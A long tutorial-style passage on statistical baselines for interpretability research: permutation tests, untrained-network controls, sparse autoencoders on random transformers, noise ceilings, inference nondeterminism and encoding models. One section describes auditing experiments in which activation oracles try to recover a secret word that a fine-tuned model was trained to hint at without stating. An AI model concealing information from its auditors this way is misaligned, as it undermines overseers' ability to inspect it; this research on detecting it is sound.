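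The shuffled labels therefore need to change as slowly as the real ones. In a circular shift, the researcher slides the label series along by a random amount and moves whatever runs off the end to the beginning. In a block permutation, the researcher cuts the series into long stretches, such as scenes or scanner runs, and shuffles those.

Labels for the hotel reviews from the previous section also need to be shuffled in blocks. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the 4,000 test tokens one by one, a probe that scores 65% will seem to be 19 standard deviations above chance. If the probe tends to get whole reviews right or wrong, the true figure is about 1.3, which the researcher would find by shuffling the labels among whole reviews.

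Circular shifts have a weakness when a label changes within a document, such as whether a token is inside a quotation. If quotations tend to come late in a document, a shift destroys that pattern, which matters because activations also carry information about a token's position. Swapping label sequences between documents of similar length would preserve the pattern.

### Testing many layers

Suppose the probe that scored 62% was the best of 40, one for each layer. If no layer contained information and the layers were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.015 about 45% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the probe's result is no longer significant. The correction also requires at least 799 shuffles, because with fewer even a perfect probe could not reach the threshold.

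The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers. The maximum statistic accounts for this correlation. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 40 layers and records only the highest score, then compares the best real score with these maxima. The corrected p-value would still be 0.015 if the layers were identical and about 0.45 if they were independent. For real layers, it would be somewhere in between. Choosing the layer on separate data makes the correction unnecessary.

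In the best-known demonstration of what happens without a correction for multiple comparisons, Bennett, Miller and Wolford in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis common at the time found voxels that appeared to respond to the task. An fMRI analysis tests every voxel separately, so if 8,000 voxels contain only noise, about eight will pass a threshold of 0.001. The researchers described their study as an argument for making the correction.

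*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 that has since been revised, recreates the effect in a language model. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations for each sentence and computed the principal components of these averages at each layer, which are the directions along which they vary most. They then correlated every component with the sentiment of the sentences, deliberately applying no correction. Some components were nominally significant, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

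The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple tests removes it. No such correction will remove the harder cases, in which results are far above chance but no better than a randomised network would give.

### Why shuffled labels are too weak

Unlike the salmon's voxels, which contained no information about the photographs, the activations of a random network such as the random BERT contain a great deal of information about the text.

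Before its first layer, BERT looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the random version, each embedding is a list of 768 random numbers. Random vectors that long are nearly at right angles to one another, so the network keeps different words apart even without any training. The average over a sentence is then a rough record of which words it contains, and the random layers distort this record without erasing it. A linear probe can classify sentiment by counting words, with a positive weight on the direction for "wonderful" and a negative weight on the direction for "boring".

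Ivanova and colleagues also take a more general argument from Pimentel and others that applies to both trained and untrained networks. If no two texts produce the same activations, the activations determine the text and all its properties. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough data could therefore decode any property of the text from any layer. A permutation test checks whether the activations and the labels are unrelated, but for almost any property of the text, the researcher already knows that they are related, so a small p-value confirms that the sample was large enough to detect the relationship.

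The same test is much more informative in brain decoding, because recordings can easily miss the signal. Kamitani and Tong's decoder fell to chance for parts of the visual cortex that their visual patterns did not stimulate, whereas a decoder would fall to chance for few layers of a language model.

Shuffling labels is still a useful check for overfitting, data leaks and coding mistakes. To support a claim about what a model has learned, researchers need a null that keeps the trivial information and removes only what the claim is about.

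### Stronger nulls

Hewitt and Liang proposed the first widely used alternative, the control task, in 2019. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cabinet" might always be category 17. Unlike shuffled labels, these can be learned by memorising each word's category. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that it could have memorised most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang found that overly expressive probes could do this, which encouraged researchers to prefer simple ones.

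A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but researchers have to change the network to test whether the model's training contributed anything.

| Baseline | What it removes | What beating it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every link between activations and labels | The score is not due to luck or overfitting | Whether the model did more than pass on its input |
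| Control task | The meaning of the labels, which stay attached to words | The probe did more than memorise a label for each word | Whether training mattered |
| Untrained network | All learned weights | Training made the property easier to decode | Whether the gain comes from the embeddings or the layers |
| Reinitialised blocks | Learned weights in some or all layers, but not in the embeddings | Those layers add something to the embeddings | What the layers compute |
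| Random rotation | The alignment of activations with individual units | The finding depends on particular units | Whether a linear probe could decode the property |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The later part of training | The property became easier to decode late in training | Which part of the later training caused this |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of these options and recommends that researchers report which one they chose. Rotation shows why the choice matters. A rotation multiplies every activation x by a matrix Q that changes its direction but not its length. If a linear probe has weights w, then the weights Qw give the same output on the rotated activations, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. Both sets of weights have the same length, so they incur the same ridge penalty. A linear probe fitted with that penalty will therefore score the same before and after rotation,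 which makes comparing the two scores uninformative. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single units, such as the claim that unit 1,507 responds to plural nouns, because it spreads that unit's activity over all the others.

Replacing only one block in the middle of a network gives the later layers input unlike anything in their training, so a drop in their scores may reflect this mismatch as well as the loss of what the block computed. Partly trained checkpoints avoid this mismatch, but a checkpoint may already have learned the property being tested, which makes it a very demanding baseline.

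### Testing against random networks

The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the untrained-network control into a formal test. The researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then calculate p with the permutation-test formula, where b is now the number of randomised copies that do at least as well as the trained network. They try this on three probing tasks with B = 100.

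One task was to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's average activations. Every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies. The later layers did show a clear upward trend compared with those copies, so the result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Still, a comparison with chance alone would have greatly exaggerated what BERT had learned.

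For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly above the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than over guessing. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so the embeddings already contain much of this information, and random layers preserve it.

The third experiment used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, but only about 38% after they had passed through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25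 standard deviations of the null. Random networks vary so little from one another that even a modest improvement can be highly significant, so a small p-value does not imply a large effect.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most widely discussed use of the untrained-network control concerns sparse autoencoders. Their dictionaries may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation, such as "legal terminology". To score the explanation, researchers give it to a language model along with passages in which some tokens are marked. The model must identify the passages whose marked tokens actually activated the latent. A high score means the explanation predicts the latent's behaviour.

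In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to several randomised versions of each. In one version they drew all the weights at random but preserved the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another they kept the trained embeddings, and in a third they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a negative control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of embeddings, with new noise each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent vector.

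In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for trained and randomised networks. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored clearly lower. This fits with a 2023 study from Anthropic, which found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

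The explanations for the random networks may be accurate. If a latent responds only to the word "file", then "the word 'file'" is an accurate explanation and easy to score. To check for such simple latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised networks, most of the activity fell on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained networks, it spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if latents there responded to more abstract features. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

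Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, in that any one passage involves only a few of the many things a text could be about, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparseness. A single linear layer preserves it. If an activation combines a few directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), which combines equally few directions. An autoencoder can recover them whether or not W has been trained.

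Some researchers thought the result was less damaging than it seemed. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that the paper's appendix showed only single-token latents as examples from random networks, and argued that such latents inflate the scores because they are the easiest to explain. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's 2023 study, in which researchers had also found many single-token latents in a random model and could make little sense of the rest. These points are a better defense of sparse autoencoders than of the scores. Heap and colleagues would accept much of them, since they write that they do not claim autoencoders fail to capture what training adds.

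*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders fitted to trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. Those fitted to the trained model did much better on most tests that use human-labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic interpretability. Ordinary probes on the raw activations scored 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. So the control can separate the two networks if the test depends on more than single words, although the random network still scored high.

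Later studies have looked for measures that do what the interpretability score could not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high interpretability scores for a random GPT-2 network, but the latents did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose a measure of how abstract a latent is. It ranked context-dependent latents above token-dependent ones in 73% to 84% of pairs.

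Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let those parts change only slightly, and fitted the rest to a trained language model as usual. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones.

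However, one of their baselines is less random than it sounds. It lets each dictionary direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the model they used typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can still learn a lot. Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, and one common type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of those directions.

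### The baseline is also an estimate

Suppose the same analysis that gave the probe's 62% score gives 60% on an untrained copy of the network. Training could then account for only two points of the result, or two of the 100 items, rather than twelve. If the two probes disagree on 20 items, the trained network's probe is right on 11 and the untrained network's on 9. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. Another untrained copy, with different random weights, might have scored 57% or 63%.

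Braun shows how a neglected baseline error can create a finding. To detect whether a model had seen certain benchmark questions in training, Braun fitted probes to separate them from questions the model had not seen. Since the two sets may also differ as texts, Braun needed a baseline for how well a probe could separate them if the model had no memory of either.

An obvious approach is to subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only simple features of the text from the probe's accuracy. In simulations without a real effect, this gave false alarms 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more data to find the useful ones, so its accuracy fell and the probe's advantage over it grew. An untrained copy of the target model avoids this bias because its activations have the same number of dimensions as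 the original's.

To solve this, Braun tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracted a "placebo" profile. For the placebo, Braun took questions the model had not seen, divided them into two groups that differed in some surface feature, and measured how well a probe could separate the groups at each layer. The method worked well in simulations.

The real test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had added either 7 or 50 copies of benchmark questions to its training data. They had picked the questions at random, so the seen and unseen ones should not have differed in any other way. One of four analyses was significant (p = 0.0075). It was for the questions with 7 copies, which is odd because 50 copies should leave a stronger trace.

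The permutation test treated the placebo profile as known, but the profile depended on how Braun divided the questions. Over eight different divisions, the standard deviation of the baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. For the significant result, the ratio was 1.31. Because the variances of independent errors add, the total uncertainty was √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the uncertainty used in the test. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to about 2.4 standard deviations, and dividing by 1.65 leaves about 1.5. After including the extra uncertainty, Braun obtained p = 0.0745 and withdrew the finding.

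The same mistake is possible with untrained networks. A researcher who subtracts the score of one random copy and then shuffles labels leaves out the variation between copies. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this variation, because the scores of 100 random copies form its null distribution. At a minimum, researchers should run several copies and report how much the scores vary.

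### What an untrained network contains

An objection to all untrained-network controls is that a random network's activations do contain information about the text. Reading sentiment from a random BERT with a probe is therefore not an error, and in that respect the comparison with a dead salmon is misleading. Heap and colleagues raise this point themselves. A random network performs a simple computation that preserves the structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder may be describing that computation faithfully.

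The objection is correct, so whether the control matters depends on the claim. If a company wants a probe that flags dangerous requests, it does not matter whether a random network would support an equally good one, except that the company could then save money by classifying the text directly. But if researchers claim that a model has learned to represent danger, their evidence is only the amount by which the model's score exceeds the untrained network's, because learning by the model cannot explain a score that an untrained network also reaches.

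A trained network's excess accuracy over an untrained one is an imperfect measure of what it has learned. If the untrained network scores 95%, the trained one can gain at most five percentage points, however differently it organises the information. Training may also replace the word-level record that the untrained network preserves with a more useful representation that supports the same accuracy. The trained network may therefore have learned something that the probing task cannot detect, even when the excess is zero.

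Researchers can often avoid this difficulty by choosing a property that individual words do not reveal. The sentences "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a word-counting probe cannot identify which animal did the chasing. A random network has much less of an advantage here, but it may preserve some information about word order, so the control is still worth running. Chess is a more extreme case because useful concepts such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depend on the whole position. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights.

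## How noise ceilings work and what replaces them in models

Chance levels and untrained networks show how high a score can get without the thing a researcher is looking for. In brain decoding, the noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach, given that part of every recording is noise that no model could predict. A correlation of 0.30 between a model's predictions and a voxel's responses is poor if the ceiling is 1, but nearly the best possible if the ceiling is 0.31.

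### Deriving the ceiling from repeated showings

Researchers separate signal from noise by showing the same stimuli more than once. They model a voxel's response to a picture as y = s + n, where the signal s is the same at every showing and the noise n changes. If S is the variance of the signal across pictures and N is the variance of the noise, the correlation between two showings is r = S/(S + N), because they share only the signal. This correlation is the reliability of the responses, meaning the share of their variance that is signal.

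When each picture is shown ten times, researchers often average the responses to the odd-numbered and even-numbered showings separately, then correlate the two averages. This split-half correlation r is the reliability of an average of five showings. The average of all ten has half as much noise variance, which raises the reliability to 2r/(1 + r), a formula known as the Spearman–Brown correction.

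A perfect model would predict the signal s exactly, but noise in the data would still limit its correlation with them to √(S/(S + N)), where S is the signal variance and N is the noise variance. This ceiling is the square root of the data's reliability. For example, a split-half correlation of 0.50 gives a reliability of 0.67 for the full data and a ceiling of 0.82, so a raw correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.82 = 0.37 after normalisation. For scores stated as a fraction of variance explained, the ceiling is the reliability itself, here 67%.

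*fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs* (Liu and Kobayashi, 2026) used this calculation to compare language models as predictors of brain activity. Three people each heard the same story ten times. Most of their 81,000 to 95,000 voxels responded so inconsistently that, with the models' token embeddings as features, the average correlation over the whole cortex was only 0.06 to 0.13. Among the more reliable voxels, it was 0.32 to 0.44.

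Their normalisation has two weaknesses. They tested on an average of five showings but divided by the ceiling for all ten, which makes the normalised scores somewhat too low. For a voxel with a split-half correlation of 0.50, the right ceiling would be √0.50 = 0.71. The more serious weakness is that the training and test sets contain the same story, and dividing by a ceiling does not correct for this. A model with no knowledge of language could memorise the voxel's response in the odd showings and correlate 0.50 with the even ones, which is 61% of the ceiling they used.

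Researchers can also calculate the ceiling without splitting the data. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* uses a method that Allen and colleagues developed for the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. They scale each voxel's responses to a variance of 1 and measure how much the responses to the same image vary between showings. The average of this over all images is the noise variance, and the remainder is the signal variance. If q is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, and n is the number of showings that go into each average, then

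ceiling = 100% × q² / (q² + 1/n).

In the visual areas of the Natural Scenes Dataset, q is typically about 0.26. The noise ceiling is then 6% of the variance for responses to a single showing of an image and 17% for responses averaged over three showings. A model that explains 6% of the variance in single responses could therefore be perfect.

### Ceilings from other people

When a study has several participants, researchers can test how well the others' data predict each person's. Nili and colleagues worked out how to do this for representational similarity analysis in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014). In this kind of analysis, researchers measure how differently a brain region responds to every pair of stimuli and check whether a model produces the same pattern of differences. The noise ceiling lies between two estimates. The upper estimate correlates each person's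 pattern with the average over all participants. It is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. The lower estimate leaves the person out of the average, and is too low because an average over fewer people is a noisier estimate of the true pattern.

If the best model falls short of this range, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches the range but the ceiling is far below 1, they need better data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that reaching the ceiling only means the present data cannot reject the model, and a larger dataset might still reveal its flaws.

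### How ceilings mislead

The ceiling is an estimate and can be too high or too low. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* found that treating fMRI noise as independent from one moment to the next gave a higher ceiling on real data, which makes models look worse than they are. Split-half ceilings changed less.

Normalisation is also unstable for unreliable voxels. A split-half correlation of 0.04 gives a ceiling of 0.28, which turns a raw correlation of 0.10 into a normalised score of 0.36. If sampling error had lowered the split-half estimate to 0.02, the normalised score would be about 0.5. Normalised scores can exceed 1, and Liu and Kobayashi cap them there, which hides this instability.

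A deeper difficulty is that the noise ceiling treats anything that repeats as signal. If a listener tenses up at the same frightening moment of a story each time, the head movement raises the ceiling. A lapse of attention lowers the ceiling, although it is a real event in the brain. CNeuroMod-THINGS therefore left out images unless the participant had pressed a button at all three showings. In comparisons between people, real individual differences also count as noise.

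### Rerunning a prompt

For activations, most of this calculation is unnecessary, because running a prompt again returns almost the same vector. The small differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An identical computation on the same machine still gives identical results, but servers process prompts in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different activations, depending on how many other people are using the server.

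*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these differences in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of end-of-prompt activations bit-for-bit identical in two of the models. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the same change typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similarly small effects on outputs. The probability of the most likely token varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in bfloat16 and less than 0.1 points in a more precise 16-bit format.

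A difference of 1% between two runs implies that noise accounts for about 0.00005 of the vector's squared length in each run. Even if only a tenth of that squared length varies from text to text, the reliability is about 0.9995, so the ceiling is practically 1. Khatri's probe results confirm this, with only 0.076% of classifications at the end of the prompt differing between runs.

At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed, because the text itself had changed. In bfloat16, changing the batch size gave a quarter of the texts a different token at that position. A tiny rounding difference can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and the model then continues with a different sentence. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed and in 0.15% where they matched. Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy, which moved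 by only 0.31 points because errors in both directions cancelled out. Researchers can avoid the problem by saving the generated text and running the model on it to collect activations.

Faulty software can cause much larger errors than rounding. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared four implementations of attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens. On one model, three of them agreed almost exactly, but the fourth gave activations whose cosine similarity to the others was only 0.87 to 0.97. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.87 differ by about half their length. Rerunning the fourth implementation would not have exposed the discrepancy, because a consistent error recurs on every run.

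### What a low score can mean

Since the recording is almost exact, measurement noise can't explain a low probe score. The activation may lack the information, or hold it in a form the probe cannot extract. The researcher may also have too few examples or be reading the wrong layer. In one of Torrielli and colleagues' experiments, a verbalizer named a hidden word 6% of the time from a layer halfway through the model and 41% from a layer three quarters of the way through. If nothing in the model's input determines the label, even a perfect reader would score below 1.

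Few interpretability studies report an explicit ceiling, the share of variation in the target that the full input could predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does. It also defines a floor, the share that a simple baseline already predicts, and measures how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a probe covers. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.8, a score of 0.6 covers a third of the distance. With a ceiling of 1, it would cover a fifth.

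In the paper, the researchers can calculate exact ceilings for artificial data because they know the process that generated every value. The paper concludes that nobody can estimate the ceiling for published probes of language models, so the researchers set it to 1, which makes those results approximate. Researchers can still estimate more modest ceilings by measuring several sources of unreliability separately.

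### Annotators and judges

Many probes learn from human labels, such as whether a reply is sarcastic. If people disagree, no probe can match all of them. Researchers can estimate the best achievable accuracy, or ceiling, from this disagreement, but using the same labels to score the probe would be circular. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring the classifier. Under this procedure, a score clearly above the ceiling is a warning of a faulty ceiling, leaked labels or mismatched methods, and cannot be interpreted as showing that the classifier is better than people.

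Verbalizers produce free text, which researchers often have another language model grade. Suppose this judge misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If a verbalizer is right with probability a, its measured accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8a. A perfect verbalizer would score 90%, one that is always wrong would score 10%, and a measured 70% would mean a true accuracy of 75%. This correction fails if the judge is lenient towards particular kinds of answers, such as vague ones.

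Researchers can assess a language-model judge by comparing it with several people. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a language-model judge graded 168 images. The judge's grades correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four people's grades, while each person's grades correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The comparison slightly favours the judge because an average of four people is more reliable than an average of three. This advantage is only about 0.02 by the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, so the judge still does at least as well as a fifth person would.

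Agreement between graders also depends on what they are grading. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people grade explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two people reached 0.80 on the quality of the descriptions but only 0.46 on whether a plan for testing the explanation was sound. Agreement between language-model judges and people was 0.75 on the descriptions and 0.48 on the test plans. A better judge would probably not help much with the test plans until people have a clearer standard for judging them.

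### Paraphrases and training seeds

The split-half method becomes useful again if researchers vary the wording instead of repeating the stimulus. They might write each of 100 statements in six ways, average a probe's output over three of the wordings, and correlate this with the average over the other three. A correlation of 0.50 would again give a reliability of 0.67 for all six. Low reliability would mean that the output depends heavily on the statement's wording. This variation may be real, unlike scanner noise, because a model can represent two phrasings of the same fact differently.

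Researchers can likewise repeat the training of the activation reader with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples, and with different samples of training data. Khatri trained each probe only once and acknowledges that this leaves no baseline for judging the largest change in accuracy at the end of the prompt, 0.47 points. Retraining the probe might have changed accuracy just as much.

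### A ceiling for sampled behaviour

Sometimes a label is unreliable because the target model's behaviour is random. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt may lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Suppose a researcher predicts refusals from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, the best possible guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling on accuracy is the mean of this value over all prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.6, no predictor can exceed 75% on single samples.

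Accuracy is also a poor measure in this example, because always answering "refusal" would score 75% too. AUC does reward a reader that knows the exact probability for every prompt, but even this reader would reach only 0.70.

Sampling each prompt several times raises the ceiling, as repeated showings do, and the formula from the Natural Scenes Dataset applies unchanged. The signal variance is the variance of p across prompts (0.0225 here), and the noise variance is the mean of p(1 − p) (0.165). A perfect reader would explain 12% of the variance in single outcomes, but 73% of the variance in refusal rates based on 20 samples per prompt.

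The researcher has to estimate p from samples, and using too few makes the ceiling too high. If p is 0.5, the more common outcome in five samples makes up 69% of them on average, although nobody can predict new samples correctly more than 50% of the time on average. A researcher can avoid this by using half the samples to find the more common outcome and the other half to score it, as with the two groups of annotators.

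The ceiling also depends on the token. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but", p is close to 1 and a reader can easily predict the refusal, though anyone could also predict it from the text alone.

### How confident an activation oracle should be

A verbalizer that samples its answers adds its own randomness. Torrielli and colleagues studied whether this randomness, or some other signal, can indicate when an answer is right. They tested four activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained on large sets of saved activations paired with the desired answers.

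The oracle's task was to name a secret word. For each of 20 words, a copy of the target model had learned to give hints about the word without writing it. The researchers gave this copy a prompt such as "Hint me", passed the activations for the last ten tokens to the oracle, and asked it for the word. With 20 words, 100 prompts and three versions of the question, each combination of oracle and method had 6,000 samples. The prompts and questions were the same for all 20 words, so an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

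The table compares five ways of attaching a confidence to an answer. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy after the answers are sorted into ten bins. AUC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| Method | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
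| Forced choice | Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Answer probability | Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Fixed labels | Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
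| Written number | A figure from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

The written number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong.

Forced choice worked best for an auditor who can list the possible answers. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password", and in 32% to 48% of these cases forced choice gave the right word. The oracle had evidently received more information than its written answer showed. However, the correct word was always on the list, and if it were missing, forced choice would still return a wrong word.

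When an auditor has no list or labelled examples, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using the agreement between samples drawn at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much the samples vary, and an auditor who knows five of the secret words can use them to tune it. The gain may be small. On one oracle, tuning lowered the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.124.

With more labelled data, they recommend rescaling the answer probability, which needs one generation instead of twenty. This advice depends on which data they held out. On the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a standard rescaling method left an error of 0.018 when the training and test samples shared the same secret words, but 0.128 when the test words were new, as they always are for an auditor looking for an unknown secret. Agreement without rescaling had an error of 0.061 on the new words. Rescaling also made calibration worse for new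 words on one of the Gemma oracles, though it helped on the other two.

Testing only 20 words also limits the precision of the results. On Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of the agreement method ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon". Treating the 6,000 samples as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points around the average of 40%, but the spread across words implies a margin of about 10 points. The ranking of the methods is more reliable. When the researchers resampled the words, prompts and questions together, each comparison they checked came out the same way in at least 98% of the resamples.

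### Why agreement does not establish truth

Reliability limits how accurate a reader can be but does not guarantee accuracy. If two readings of the same activation correlate at 0.50, neither can be expected to correlate with the truth above 0.71. If the readings correlated perfectly, that limit would disappear, but both could still be wrong.

The oracle experiments show that agreement can easily rise without accuracy rising too. At a temperature of 0.3, the oracle for Gemma 2 9B was right 22% of the time, yet the agreement among its samples differed from its accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points. Raising the temperature to 2 reduced the gap to 5 points and hardly changed accuracy. An agreement of 80% therefore can't be interpreted until someone has compared agreement with accuracy on known answers at the same temperature.

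Repeated samples also share the causes of their errors. Some of the oracles' wrong answers copied a word from the question, and that mistake can recur each of the twenty times the same question is asked. Changing the wording of the question, the layer or the oracle is a better test, because an error that depends on one of them may disappear when it changes.

Even a varied group of raters can share a bias. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used seven language models from six companies to classify 186 claims from interpretability papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the type of evidence behind a claim and 0.56 for the strength of its wording. The second figure was below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even near-perfect agreement would not have shown that the classifications were correct, because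 the models learned from much of the same public text and could all misclassify a claim in the same way.

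## Comparing encoding models

A probe can produce repeatable results and score far above every baseline, yet detect a different property from the one it is named after, because properties of text tend to occur together. Formal letters use longer words than text messages, so a probe trained to detect formality may succeed at a layer that only carries information about word length. Neuroscientists face the same problem whenever they use natural stories or films. They often reverse the analysis, predicting the brain recordings from each candidate property and comparing the predictions.

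Ivanova and colleagues, following a 2011 review by Naselaris and others, recommend using encoding models to compare feature sets. Suppose word length drives 80 voxels in a region of 100, while formality drives only two. If those two voxels are not very noisy, a decoder can read both properties almost perfectly, because it can ignore the other 98 when decoding formality. An encoding model has to predict all 100, so it would show that word length explains far more of the region's activity.

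### Fitting and scoring the model

Researchers usually fit a separate ridge regression for each voxel. Let y be the voxel's responses to the training stimuli, and let X be a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each feature. The regression finds the list of weights β that minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖².

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and the second is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Researchers use validation data to choose the size of the penalty, α. In fMRI studies, they often also add delayed copies of every feature, because the blood response lags behind the stimulus.

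The score on held-out data is the fraction of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average response in the training data. Many studies report the correlation between y and ŷ instead, which is more forgiving. If the true responses are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. But if the training average was 2, R² is −6, because guessing the average would have given much smaller errors.

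A positive R² for one model is weak evidence for that model, since even a bad model can explain some variation if it has enough fitted weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call treating such a result as support the "single-model-significance fallacy", and they recommend comparing several models on the same data.

### Dividing the explained variation

Rival feature sets usually overlap, so researchers also fit a model that contains both. Suppose feature set A has an R² of 0.40, B has 0.35, and the two together have 0.45. Variance partitioning then gives:

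- unique to A: 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10
- unique to B: 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05
- shared: 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.30

Most of what each set explains, the other also explains, and no analysis of the same data can assign the 0.30 to one of them. Researchers would need new stimuli in which A and B vary separately.

The shared part can be negative. If A is a signal plus noise and B is the same noise alone, and the signal and noise have equal variance, then A explains 0.5 of the signal's variance, B explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The formula gives a shared part of −0.5, which means the sets explain more together than the sum of their separate scores.

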